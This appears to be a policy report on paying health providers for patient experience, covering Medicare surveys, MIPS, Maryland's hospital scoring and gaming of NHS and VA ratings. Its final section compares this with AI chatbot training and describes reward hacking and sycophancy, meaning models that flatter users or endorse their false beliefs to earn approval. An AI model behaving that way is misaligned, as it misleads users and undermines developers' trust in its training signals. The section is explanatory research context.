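The obvious remedy is to make the survey compulsory. Roberts and colleagues could test part of this because only practices with 100 or more clinicians had to publish. They compared practices of 111 to 150 clinicians, which had to publish, with practices of 50 to 89, which did not. They left out practices of 90 to 110 because a few clinicians joining or leaving could move them across the threshold.

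The researchers measured patients' experience with a different survey, which CMS sends every year to a representative sample of people in traditional Medicare. A practice could not influence this survey by deciding what to report. They used insurance claims to match each person to the practice that provided most of their primary care visits, which gave them 21,738 respondents at 2,186 practices. They compared care in 2011–2013 with care in 2015–2016, leaving out 2014 as a transition year, and adjusted for patients' health, age, income and region.

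The rule led more practices to publish survey results. Between 2014 and 2015–2016, the share reporting them rose by 36.7 percentage points among the larger practices and 4.4 points among the smaller ones, but patients noticed no difference.

| Patient experience, 0 to 100 scale | Average before, larger practices | Estimated effect, in points | Estimated effect, in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) |
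|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 80.6 | −0.05 | −0.03 (−0.64 to 0.58) |
| Rating of primary physician | 90.1 | −0.17 | −0.16 (−1.12 to 0.79) |
| Physician's communication | 88.2 | 0.19 | 0.15 (−0.68 to 0.97) |
| Timely access to care | 66.2 | −0.24 | −0.10 (−0.55 to 0.34) |
| Access to specialists | 84.8 | 0.95 | 0.38 (−0.49 to 1.25) |
| Care coordination | 80.4 | 0.48 | 0.32 (−0.38 to 1.01) |

The study rules out a gain of more than about one point on the 0 to 100 scale. But practices differed little, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points for the composite, so the study can't rule out a gain large enough to lift a middle-ranked practice to about the 72nd percentile. The two groups had similar trends before the rule, which supports the comparison. The sample left out practices in Medicare's accountable care organisations, because they reported patient experience through another survey.

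This was a test of publication, so it doesn't show what would have happened if Medicare had also made the survey count towards pay. In another study, on pay, Roberts, Alan Zaslavsky and Michael McWilliams looked for jumps in performance at the practice sizes where the Value Modifier's incentives began or grew stronger. According to Harvard Medical School's summary, they warned that such programmes may widen disparities without improving performance on average. That study covered the compulsory measures. The case for ending choice is therefore mainly that scores would become comparable and practices would no longer be paid for choosing well. There is little evidence that care would improve.

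### More choice in the next programme

Congress replaced the Value Modifier and the reporting programme with the Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS), which began in 2017. Large practices no longer had to publish their survey results, and every practice could choose most of what Medicare judged it on. *Using Patient‐Reported Information to Improve Clinical Practice*, written soon after Congress passed the law creating MIPS in 2015, had instead predicted that the new payment models would all probably include patient experience.

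MIPS combines four categories (quality, cost, improvement activities and the use of electronic records) into a score out of 100, which adjusts payments two years later. In the quality category, clinicians report six measures from a list that had 271 entries in the first year. Roberts and colleagues note that CMS wanted this flexibility to encourage wide participation and to suit different kinds of practice. For example, CMS's fact sheet on the MIPS version of the patient survey, *2023 Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (CAHPS)*, says the survey may not suit groups that provide no primary care, such as a group of surgeons.

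A group that wants to use the survey must register by the end of June and pay an approved company to run it. CMS draws the sample from Medicare's own records, so a group can decline the whole survey but can't leave dissatisfied patients off a list, as a hospital might with HCAHPS. The result counts as one of the six quality measures. In 2023 quality was worth 30% of the total score, so the survey was worth about 5%, compared with 25% for patient experience in the hospital payment score. Running the survey also earned credit as an improvement activity.

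A group can get that credit without much risk to its quality score. As MedPAC explained, CMS counts the six highest-scoring measures when a clinician reports more than six. If a group runs the survey and reports six other measures, CMS leaves out the survey result if it is the lowest. The group therefore doesn't have to predict whether its patients' answers will help, as practices did under the Value Modifier, although CMS can still publish the survey scores.

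Beyond the survey, MedPAC objected that MIPS gave each clinician a composite score based on a different, self-chosen mix of measures. It wanted clinical outcomes, patient experience and cost judged together on the same measures for everyone. Clinicians had 403 options in 2017, counting each way of reporting a measure separately. CMS classed 113 of them as "topped out", meaning that nearly everyone did well, and another 145 had no benchmark. MedPAC also estimated the first-year cost of reporting at $1.3 billion.

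In 2018 MedPAC voted 14 to 2 to recommend that Congress abolish MIPS, but Congress kept it. Under MedPAC's proposed replacement, clinicians could form groups, and CMS would judge every group on the same measures, including patient experience, which it would calculate from claims and surveys. Clinicians would not have to choose or report any measures. MedPAC conceded that the rewards might be too small to change behaviour much, and said the aim was partly to get clinicians used to being judged as groups.

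The first year's scores support some of the criticism. Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between the Physician Quality Score in the Merit-Based Incentive Payment System*, studied more than 38,000 surgeons, anaesthetists and intensive care doctors and found that half had a quality score of 92 or higher. Hospitals whose doctors scored well did not have fewer serious complications after surgery. A hospital-wide complication rate is an imprecise measure of one specialty's work, and the researchers did find a link when they compared cardiac surgeons' scores with deaths after heart bypass surgery. Death rates were 0.41 percentage points higher at hospitals whose cardiac surgeons were in the lowest tenth of scores than at those in the top half. The researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they ran, so a few of their positive results may be due to chance.

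### The position in 2026

The survey is still optional for ordinary groups, according to CMS's web page *CAHPS for MIPS Survey*, updated in March 2026. Accountable care organisations in Medicare's main savings programme must use it. A clinician needs 75 points out of 100 to avoid a penalty for performance in 2026 to 2028, according to CMS's *2026 Part B Claims Quality Reporting Quick Start Guide*.

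On November 4, 2026, CMS announced that it will end the traditional version of MIPS starting with the 2031 performance year. Clinicians who stay in MIPS will then have to use its "Value Pathways", smaller sets of measures for a specialty or condition. According to MDinteractive, a company that submits clinicians' data to CMS, clinicians in a pathway report four quality measures instead of six. From 2027, at least one of the four must be a "core measure" that CMS chooses for their specialty, but small practices are exempt.

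This narrows clinicians' choice, but they still pick the other three measures in a pathway and can often choose among core measures too. The full list of measures is also shrinking, from 190 in 2026 to 180 in 2027. Some of the changes make patients' views less likely to count. CMS is abolishing the requirement to report a "high-priority" measure, which groups with no suitable outcome measure could meet by using the survey. It is also dropping a separate measure based on patients' reports of their primary care, because so few clinicians chose it that CMS could not calculate a benchmark.

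## Maryland's heavier weight on patient experience

In Maryland, the patient survey has been the largest part of every hospital's score. The state is exempt from Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, so one of the national studies could use its hospitals as controls. It runs its own version, Quality-Based Reimbursement, which began in July 2009, three years before the national program. A state agency, the Health Services Cost Review Commission (HSCRC), sets what insurers pay Maryland's hospitals and chooses the weights in the score.

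CMS renews the exemption each year if the state shows that its results match or beat the nation's. Since 2014 HSCRC has also given each hospital a fixed yearly budget for patients of all insurers. A fixed budget rewards a hospital for spending less, and the score is meant to stop it from saving money by letting care get worse.

### A scale with no shared pool

A Maryland hospital can win or lose up to 2% of its inpatient revenue, according to HSCRC's *Maryland Rate Year 2028 Quality Based Reimbursement Program Measure Standards* (2026). The national programme's figure is also 2%, but Maryland's applies to revenue from every insurer. The 44 hospitals in HSCRC's *Final Recommendations for Updating the Quality-Based Reimbursement Program* (2017) had average inpatient revenue of about $198 million, so the average hospital had about $4 million at stake, compared with less than $800,000 under the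 national programme.

Maryland awards points for the survey almost exactly as CMS does, with the same national thresholds and benchmarks. It converts the total score *T* into money differently. HSCRC picks a cut-point *c*, and

change in revenue = −2% × (*c* − *T*)/*c* if *T* is below *c*,

change in revenue = 2% × (*T* − *c*)/(80 − *c*) if *T* is above *c*,

with the full 2% reward at 80 points. Hospitals don't compete for a pool, so all of them can win or all can lose. This also means that a hospital that games its score takes nothing from its neighbours.

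The cut-point strongly affects how many hospitals are rewarded or penalised. HSCRC's original scale for 2017 did not allow for improvement points, and 36 of the 44 hospitals were due a reward despite what the staff called relatively poor performance. HSCRC changed the scale after the year had ended, which turned a net gain of $27 million for hospitals into a net loss of $10 million. It has also revised the cut-point after the fact in more recent years. When it set the 2027 policy, HSCRC reported that a cut-point of 41 would have penalised 36 hospitals for 2025, and that lowering it to 32 reduced the number to 24.

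### How heavy the weight really is

HSCRC's rate years run from July to June, so rate year 2027 began in July 2026. Payments in that rate year reflect care delivered in 2025.

| Rate year | Patient experience domain | Survey answers alone | Safety | Clinical care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 45% | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 2018 and 2019 | 50% | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| 2024 | 50% | 45% | 35% | 15% |
| 2027 | 60% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
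| 2028 | 38% | 25% | 31% | 31% |

The patient experience domain's weight stayed at 50% through 2025 and rose to 60% in 2026. A later HSCRC paper dates the 50% weight to 2017, but the hospital scores published for that year are consistent with 45%. Maryland has no spending domain because its fixed budgets are meant to control costs.

The state chose these weights because its hospitals did badly on the survey, not because it thought patient experience was half of good hospital care. CMS pointed out that the hospitals lagged in its 2015 and 2016 exemption letters and strongly favoured a heavier weight. HSCRC's staff argued that the state had committed to stronger incentives in return for the exemption.

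The 60% weight also overstates how much the patient survey counts. In 2027, a third of the domain measures how long patients admitted through the emergency department spend there and whether people with chronic conditions get a timely follow-up visit. The survey's own share therefore fell when HSCRC raised the domain from 50% to 60%.

Most of the remaining difference from the national programme is in points that are easy to get. Top-box scores on the six survey dimensions make up 20% of Maryland's 2027 total, so each dimension point is worth 0.33 percentage points, the same as nationally. The extra survey weight goes to consistency points, which count for 10% instead of 5%, and to a separate set of scores worth another 10%. A hospital with the state's average survey results would be at or just below the national median on all six dimensions. It would earn no achievement points but would already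 have about 17.7 of the 20 consistency points, so doubling their weight adds little incentive to improve. The incentive was stronger in 2019, when the survey had eight dimensions and a 50% weight, making each point worth about 0.5, twice the national figure.

In 2017, safety scores differentiated Maryland hospitals more than survey scores did, even though safety had the smaller weight. Nearly all the hospitals scored low on the survey, so their survey scores varied less. The standard deviation of hospitals' scores was about 11 points out of 100 on the survey and 22 on safety. Multiplied by the weights, that gives 5.0 points of the total for the survey and 7.6 for safety.

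All five hospital organisations that commented on the 2028 policy asked for three equal domains, according to HSCRC. The commission chose 38% for patient experience, to make room for emergency waits and follow-up visits. Under a new agreement with CMS, Maryland's hospitals will join the national programme for traditional Medicare patients in 2029 or 2030, and the state can keep its own score for all other patients.

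### Ten years with the same gap

The table compares top-box scores for the year to September 2015, from HSCRC's 2017 paper, with scores for the year to September 2025, from CMS.

| Survey measure | Maryland, 2015 | Nation, 2015 | Maryland, 2025 | Nation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 65 | 72 | 66 | 72 |
| Communication with nurses | 76 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| Communication with doctors | 79 | 82 | 77 | 80 |
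| Communication about medicines | 60 | 65 | 57 | 62 |
| Cleanliness and quietness | 61.5 | 68 | 61.5 | 67 |
| Discharge information | 86 | 87 | 86 | 86 |

Changes to the questionnaire make the scores slightly hard to compare over time, but the gaps have barely changed. HSCRC was already reporting "little or no improvement" in 2017. Maryland now has the lowest score of any state for communication with nurses, and only Delaware and New Jersey have a lower overall rating.

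Those two neighbours use the standard national weight, as do New York and Connecticut, which tie with Maryland at 66. This suggests something about the region's hospitals or patients keeps scores down, whatever the payment formula. Hospital size may be part of the reason, because the national average includes many tiny hospitals, which do well on the survey, and Maryland has fewer of them than most states.

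From rate year 2024, HSCRC also based a tenth of the total score on linear scores, which count improvement anywhere on the scale. Staff had said they would recommend reducing or dropping the linear measures if top-box scores did not improve. They saw no evidence of a benefit, and the 2028 policy drops the measures. This was a weak test because it had no comparison group and only a few years of data.

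### Recorded deaths and actual deaths

Maryland's risk-adjusted rate of deaths in hospital, one of the clinical measures scored alongside the patient survey, fell over the same period, from 2.87% in rate year 2014 to 2.15% in calendar 2015. The measure excluded patients coded as receiving palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than cure, so the improvement may partly reflect changes in coding.

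HSCRC's staff concluded that the exclusion had contributed. The share of deaths with the palliative code rose from 43% in 2013 to 61% in 2015. Deaths without the code, the only ones that could count, fell 37%, from 7,480 to 4,713. Yet the hospitals' overall death rate barely changed, from 1.97 per 100 discharges in 2013 to 1.94 in 2015.

Some of the extra coding may reflect better care for dying patients or more complete records, and HSCRC did not accuse anyone of gaming. But a hospital could improve this measure by adding a code to a chart. Survey scores, which didn't change, depended on responses from discharged patients. HSCRC ended the exclusion from rate year 2019.

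### The 2024 study of fixed budgets

Shammas, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether the fixed budgets changed what patients reported in *Patient experience with hospital care following the Maryland global budget revenue model*. They expected an improvement because survey ratings affect the size of a hospital's budget. They used difference-in-differences to compare 43 Maryland hospitals with 801 hospitals in other states from 2010 to 2016, with 2014 as the first year under the new budgets. They left out states that had not expanded Medicaid when Maryland did. They also left out states that had already passed a law on involving family caregivers, because such a law may itself raise survey scores.

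| Survey measure | Estimated effect, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Without adjusting for county characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Would definitely recommend | −1.19 (−1.97 to −0.41) | −1.49 (−3.61 to 0.63) |
| Overall rating of 9 or 10 | −0.93 (−1.71 to −0.15) | −1.47 (−3.35 to 0.41) |
| Room always clean | 1.10 (0.20 to 2.00) | 0.89 (−0.59 to 2.37) |

The other seven measures, including communication with nurses and doctors, showed no clear change. Ratings can rise even when the estimate is negative. Maryland's average overall rating rose from 64.2 before 2014 to 65.0 afterwards, while the other hospitals' average rose more, from 70.4 to 72.9.

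These effects are small, and the evidence for them is fragile. None of the three is statistically significant without the adjustment. With ten measures tested, only the fall in recommendations would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. Maryland is a single state, so the estimates also include the effects of anything else that happened only there after 2014.

HSCRC also raised the survey's weight to 45% for patients treated in the year to September 2015 and to 50% for those treated in the following year, both within the study's "after" period. Every Maryland hospital got both the fixed budget and the heavier weight, so the estimate of −0.93 combines their effects. The budgets might have lowered scores by two points and the heavier weight raised them by one, or the weight might have had no effect. Separating the two would require hospitals with fixed budgets and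 an ordinary survey weight, and Maryland had none.

### Why the weight may have done so little

Maryland puts the heaviest weight on patient experience of any state and has some of the worst scores. The low scores came first, and HSCRC raised the weight because of them, so they don't prove that paying for patient experience doesn't work. It is more useful to know that the gap did not close in ten years, though it might have widened without the heavier weight, as it was doing slightly before 2015.

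As with the national programme, the flat scores suggest that hospitals had little success in coaching patients, even though patient experience made up as much as half of their score. Either coaching doesn't work well or Maryland's hospitals didn't use it much more than hospitals elsewhere.

Crowded emergency departments are a plausible cause of the low scores. In the year to September 2015, patients admitted through a Maryland emergency department typically spent 364 minutes there, compared with 280 nationally. On the similar measure that HSCRC uses now, the statewide median is 562 minutes. Patients may rate a hospital lower after waiting that long. At an October 2024 meeting recorded by the Maryland Hospital Association (MHA, 2024), hospitals blamed the scores on delays in moving patients to wards and on low response rates. The legislature has requested about a dozen reports on crowding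 since 1994, before hospitals had fixed budgets, but some critics suspect that these budgets make it worse by rewarding hospitals for cutting staff and beds.

Patient mix does not explain much of the gap between Maryland's patient experience scores and the nation's. In Maryland's data for 2021 to 2024, 75% of surgical patients rated their hospital 9 or 10, compared with 65% of medical patients, so moving routine surgery out of hospitals would lower a state's average even if care did not change. CMS's adjustment for patient mix should remove much of that effect from the published scores. Differences by race are small overall but large in maternity care, where 72% of white patients and 65% of Black patients gave a top rating. Maryland's response rate, 20% compared with 23% nationally, is also too close to the average to explain much.

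With a cut-point of 32, one more point on a survey dimension is worth about $41,000 a year to an average Maryland hospital that is below the cut-point. A hospital at the state average would earn that point on the overall rating if nearly two more patients in every hundred gave it a 9 or 10. The $41,000 is five times what the national programme would pay the hypothetical hospital described earlier, but it wouldn't cover one more full-time nurse. Under a fixed budget, a hospital that attracts more patients by treating them well does not automatically earn more, so the score has to provide an incentive that elsewhere comes from the market.

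The money also arrives six to eighteen months after the year it rewards, on a scale that HSCRC may have changed in the meantime. Shammas and colleagues add that the survey is too slow and too general to show a hospital what to fix. CMS eventually asked the state for an improvement plan as well as a heavier weight. HSCRC hired a chief patient experience officer and set up a group in which hospitals share methods such as regular nurse rounds and bedside handovers. In December 2025 it gave hospitals a dashboard that breaks down survey answers by type of patient.

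## Gaming under two public rating schemes: English hospitals and US veterans' hospitals

Maryland's flat survey scores are indirect evidence that its hospitals had little success in coaching patients. Two other public rating schemes offer more direct evidence of gaming. In England, official inspectors found that ambulance services had altered their recorded response times. At a veterans' hospital in Oregon, doctors alleged that managers turned away sick patients to protect the hospital's rating, and the government denied it.

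### How England decided the stars

England's National Health Service (NHS) provides tax-funded care through public bodies called trusts, which run hospitals, ambulances and other services. From 2001 to 2005 the government published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each trust. The ratings covered general hospitals first, then ambulance services from 2002, and eventually about 600 organisations, according to *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006). Gwyn Bevan had helped develop the ratings at the national inspectorate, the Commission for Health Improvement.

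Each rating combined about 50 measures in two tiers. The first was a small set of "key targets", mostly for waiting times. The rest formed a "balanced scorecard", which included patient surveys and clinical indicators. According to Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament, a member asked how much weight clinical excellence had, and the minister answered that there were nine clinical indicators but gave no weights.

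In practice the key targets were minimum standards. The main one for ambulance services was to reach 75% of category A calls (those that may be immediately life-threatening) within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) sets out the penalties for 2004–05. A service that reached between 65% and 74% got two penalty points, and one below 65% got six. Four points meant one star and six meant none, so a service at 64% got zero stars however well it did on everything else. The scorecard mainly separated two-star trusts from three-star ones, by a method so complex that trusts had trouble working out why their rating had changed.

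English hospital managers had more at stake than their American counterparts, whose hospitals typically gained or lost less than half of one percent of their Medicare payments. In 2001 the health secretary called the 12 hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004 the *Sun*, a newspaper with a circulation of over three million, ran a two-page spread on the bosses of nine zero-star hospitals. Nurses at one such hospital asked for changing rooms because people were accosting them in the street when they wore their uniforms. Three-star trusts received public praise and more freedom from central control.

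### Ambulances that arrived in just under eight minutes

Ambulance trusts improved most on the calls that decided their star ratings. The table uses Bevan and Hamblin's figures to show how many trusts met each standard, out of 32 in the first year and 31 in the others.

| Standard | Place in the rating | 2000–01 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 22 | 26 |
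| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (19 in rural areas) | Key target | 19 | 21 | 25 |
| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 minutes (19 in rural areas) | Scorecard until 2004 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wales had the same eight-minute target but no public ranking, and its ambulances met the target for only about half of category A calls between 2001 and 2004. The Welsh government responded by lowering the share of calls that had to meet it to 65% and then to 60%.

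Some of the English gain existed only on paper. The Commission for Health Improvement counted how many calls each service had answered at every response time. The count should fall gradually as the times get longer. In about a third of services it instead jumped or bulged around eight minutes, which implied that staff had "corrected" slightly late arrivals to make them punctual. To test this, the Commission fitted a trend to the calls between 7:01 and 8:00, used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the records. For most of the services with a significant jump, the real number fell outside the range that chance would explain. (One service had a spike at every whole minute. Its staff were rounding times by hand, which is poor record-keeping rather than gaming.)

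The Commission estimated that the most dramatic corrections improved a service's result by at most 6%. Results had risen by up to 20% since 1999, so Bevan and Hamblin conclude that much of the improvement was genuine. That seems right where altered times are concerned, but the estimate doesn't cover other kinds of gaming. Each service also decided which calls belonged in category A, and the share of calls placed there ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if they expected to reach it in time, or changed its category afterwards. The Commission found hard evidence of this at just one trust.

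In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one trust contacted the NHS fraud service, an audit found that six of 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately and that some had changed a call's urgency after the job was done. Another audit found that control room staff in Wiltshire had altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The Commission had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier.

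### Four hours in the emergency department

A key target required English hospitals to deal with 90% of emergency department patients within four hours from March 2003, and 98% from January 2005. Bevan and Hood, in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006), report that the share of patients who spent more than four hours there fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, although more people were using the service. Patients were also more satisfied.

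Bevan and Hood list five ways in which hospitals responded that had little to do with better emergency care:

- departments released a cluster of patients right at the four-hour mark, though the peak was much less dramatic than the ambulance spike
- managers brought in extra staff for the period when the government measured performance
- they cancelled planned operations in the same period
- some kept patients queuing in ambulances outside until the department was confident of seeing them within four hours
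- to meet a separate target of 12 hours for getting emergency patients into a bed, some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds

The second of these did help the patients who arrived that week. The fourth may have led to deaths, because an ambulance parked outside a hospital can't answer another call. It also counted against the ambulance trust's rating, not the hospital's, because the government assessed the two separately.

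Patient surveys, which hospitals could not edit, showed worse performance than the hospitals' own records. In 2004–05 the official share of patients seen within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had been seen in that time. Gaming need not explain the whole 19-point gap, because patients may misremember, or count from when they walked in rather than when a clerk registered them.

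### Whether gaming struck the key targets or the scorecard

Nearly all the documented manipulation concerned waiting and response times, the areas covered by the key targets. Trusts seem to have paid less attention to scorecard items rather than manipulating them. The ambulance standard for less urgent calls was a scorecard item for most of the period, and the number of services that met it gradually fell. In the last year it was no longer on the scorecard, and even fewer services met it.

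The evidence is skewed toward key targets, because the inspectors who found the spikes were looking at those targets and nobody audited the data systematically. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from the penalty points. A trust that badly missed one key target got zero stars, whereas a trust could not know in advance what a scorecard result would be worth, because that depended on how other trusts did.

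This is a problem for one of Bevan and Hood's remedies, which is to keep managers unsure how the government will measure performance, much as drivers do not know whether a particular speed camera is on. The scorecard was the uncertain part of the rating, and on the ambulance figures it produced little effort of any kind. Uncertainty about when an inspector will look may work better than uncertainty about how much a result counts. Their other remedy, an independent body to audit the data, avoids this problem.

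Neither tier protected services outside the rating. A large hospital in Bristol met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Staff reports of clinical incidents showed that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and a parliamentary committee thought the true number was probably higher. Another study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relation between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

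Across the studies they review, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their figures. The lower figure comes from spot checks on waiting lists at 41 trusts, three of which had deliberately misreported, and the higher one from the ambulance services. These are different kinds of conduct, so the range does not estimate how common gaming was overall. The number of patients waiting over a year for a planned admission fell from 67,000 in March 1998 to 24 in March 2005. The Audit Commission checked samples of the waiting data and concluded that errors did not undermine the national trend. Bevan later defended the regime in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, arguing that it brought real improvements and ended a system that had rewarded failure.

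England has league tables again, based on a score from 1 (best) to 4. One scoring method in NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27* gives the top score to every organisation that reaches a target, so a trust gains nothing on that measure by doing better than the target.

### The veterans' rating and the Roseburg allegation

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for veterans. Its rating, Strategic Analytics for Improvement and Learning (SAIL), has nine domains for quality and one for efficiency, covering areas such as deaths, complications, length of stay and patient experience. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oregon VA hospital allegedly turned patients away to increase quality rating*, the department used 110 indicators to give its facilities one to five stars, and said that 82% of the facilities improved in 2016.

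The veterans' hospital in Roseburg, Oregon, is small and rural and has no intensive care unit. In January 2018, the New York Times article *At Veterans Hospital in Oregon, a Push for Better Ratings* reported claims by doctors and other staff there that managers had restricted admissions to improve the hospital's rating. It opens with Walter Savage, an 81-year-old veteran who came to the emergency room malnourished and dehydrated, with broken ribs from a fall. Two doctors wanted to admit him and there were plenty of empty beds, but a nurse who enforced the administration's restrictions said he was not sick enough. He waited nine hours in the emergency room.

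Other staff told the Times that a policy of avoiding the sickest patients began in 2016 and that the hospital then rose from one star to two, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Oregon VA hospital administrators cherry-pick patients to improve quality metrics, clinicians say*. A group of physicians wrote in a letter that sending the sickest patients elsewhere, or not admitting them, had raised managers' bonuses at the expense of safety. The blog post *Roseburg VA Death Panel Rejects Sick Veterans To Rig Performance Ratings*, a hostile account that relies on the Times, adds that one doctor said managers switched patients to hospice status after doctors refused to do so. If the rating left out hospice deaths, as Maryland's mortality measure once left out patients with a palliative care code, deaths among these patients would not have counted.

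Savage's case only partly fits the broader allegation. The nurse refused him because he was not sick enough, whereas the staff complained mainly that the hospital excluded people who were too sick. A hospital that wanted only patients who would recover quickly could turn away both, but his case alone does not establish that motive.

### What the department said and what reviewers found

The department called the Times story false. In a statement to a radio programme, published with WNYC's *Patients Paid The Price as VA Hospital Manipulated Metrics for Better Ratings*, it argued that Roseburg had only one star and would have had more if it were manipulating its data. This argument proves little, because a hospital can manipulate its data and still get a low rating, and poor results give managers a stronger motive to try. The hospital's director, Doug Paxton, said that the story rested on hearsay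 and that nobody had brought him evidence.

Ron Wyden, a US senator for Oregon, gave a different account after meeting VA officials that month. He said they had admitted using an "inappropriate admissions system" for over a year and had since stopped. But Cruz Guevarra (2018), in *Wyden*, a report for Oregon's public broadcaster, notes that it was unclear whether he meant the practice described in the Times. The department replaced Paxton in February and, in announcing the change, described Roseburg as one of its 15 lowest-performing facilities.

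The department's inspector general made an unannounced visit in March 2018. VA OIG's *Comprehensive Healthcare Inspection Program Review of the Roseburg VA Health Care System* (2018) mentions "alleged inappropriate hospital admission practices to improve performance ratings" among the concerns surrounding the departure of several leaders, but neither confirms nor rejects the allegation. It found that patient satisfaction could be improved, and identified no substantial organisational risks in its review of serious incidents, safety indicators and accreditation findings. None of its seven recommendations was about admissions. The department's medical inspector and the Joint Commission had also visited, but the inspector general's overview does not give their conclusions.

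A hospital like this one may also have an innocent reason to refuse some patients. VA OIG's *Healthcare Inspection Provider Availability VA Roseburg*, from an earlier inspection, found that Roseburg admitted only patients it had the staff and equipment to treat. A hospital with no intensive care unit should send some people elsewhere. Knowing how often managers overruled doctors who thought the hospital could treat a patient would help show whether they set the limit for safety or for the rating.

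### How refusing patients can raise a score

A risk-adjusted rating compares a hospital's actual deaths with the number a statistical model predicts, so a hospital can improve its rating by turning away patients whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose a hospital admits 450 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and 50 very frail patients, of whom 20% die, for a total of 9 + 10 = 19 deaths. If the model puts the frail patients' risk at 10%, because their records omit much of what makes them frail, it predicts 9 + 5 = 14 deaths, and the hospital appears to have 36% more deaths than it should. If the hospital turned the 50 frail patients away, its actual and predicted deaths would both be nine, and it would look average without having treated anyone better.

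If the model had predicted the full 20%, refusing those patients would have gained nothing. The incentive to refuse patients comes from the difference between their real and predicted risk. Records would show Savage's broken ribs, but not necessarily that he lived alone and could no longer look after himself.

Heart surgery has raised the same worry. New York State began publishing death rates for bypass operations by hospital and surgeon in 1989, and by 1992 it had the lowest risk-adjusted rate in the country. Researchers cited by Bevan and Hamblin concluded that such reports give providers a reason to decline difficult patients. The evidence of this in England is only anecdotal. Still, one extra death can raise an individual surgeon's rate by half, since a surgeon who does 100 operations a year with a 2% death rate expects only two deaths.

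### Whether the other domains would have registered the harm

| Conduct | Status of the evidence | What could have registered the harm |
|---|---|---|
| English ambulance services changed late times to punctual ones | Inspectors found it in about a third of services | Survival figures after cardiac arrest, which the rating lacked |
| English hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances | Inspectors reported it | The ambulance service's rating, but not the hospital's |
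| A Bristol hospital cancelled follow-up eye appointments | A parliamentary committee reported it | Staff incident reports, outside the rating |
| Roseburg refused patients to raise its rating | Staff alleged it and the department denied it | Possibly waiting times or efficiency |

In the English cases, the rating scheme either did not measure the harm caused by gaming or gave that measure too little weight. Good results on scorecard measures could not make up for a missed key target, so managers had little reason to protect performance on those measures.

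Roseburg differs because SAIL did include deaths, complications and patient surveys. If the allegation is true, those domains did not prevent gaming because they count mainly the people a hospital admits. A veteran sent home from the emergency room is not included in the figures for deaths on the ward, infections caught there or inpatient surveys. Refusing to admit him may improve several domains at once, including length of stay if he would have recovered slowly. Adding domains that cover the same patients therefore increases the reward for not admitting someone. Doctors' practices that left a poor survey out of their score and insurers that merged contracts also changed what counted, but they did not have to refuse anyone care.

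Empty beds still cost money, so they could have lowered the efficiency score. A nine-hour stay in the emergency room might also have lowered the waiting-time score, if the rating counted such waits. These measures were small parts of a composite with 110 indicators, and higher scores elsewhere could have offset them.

A measure based on everyone who arrives at the hospital would have been harder to game. The English survey whose results differed from the official four-hour figures covered people who had been to an emergency department, whether or not they were admitted. A similar survey in Roseburg could have included Savage.

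## Mixing user approval with other rewards in AI training

Companies that train AI chatbots have much the same design problem as CMS. They want answers that people like and that are also correct and safe, so they score each of these qualities and combine the scores into one number. Training then adjusts the chatbot to raise that number, so a badly chosen mixture can do damage much faster than it would in a hospital.

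### Approval rewards and outcome rewards

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from a vast amount of writing. Its developers then train it on examples of good answers. After that comes reinforcement learning, in which they give the model a prompt, have it write some answers, rate each one, and adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to produce the higher-rated answers. The rating is the reward signal. A widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares each answer with others to the same prompt:

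advantage = (reward − average for the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. CMS uses the same arithmetic as the advantage calculation to put hospital measures on a common scale for its star ratings, but it compares thousands of hospitals, while a training group may have four or sixteen answers.

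Approval rewards come from people's reactions. The simplest is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer. Developers can also collect choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, a reward model, to predict which one people will prefer. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trains the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and their reward model uses a standard formula:

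probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, people should choose A about 73% of the time. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of answers that no person has read.

Outcome rewards come from a program that checks the result by running code against a set of tests or comparing the final number with the known solution. User approval and outcome rewards have roughly the same gaps as patient surveys and clinical measures, respectively. Users know whether an explanation made sense to them but often can't tell whether it was right, and an automated check shows only whether the result passed.

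Either kind of reward invites reward hacking, in which the model earns high reward in ways its designers did not intend. For approval, the usual worry is sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines narrowly as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt reveals it. In everyday use, the word also covers flattery and excessive agreement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied the general problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using one fixed reward model to stand in for human raters and training a second on its judgments. Because the second model copies the first imperfectly, pushing its score too high can lower the score the first model gives the answers.

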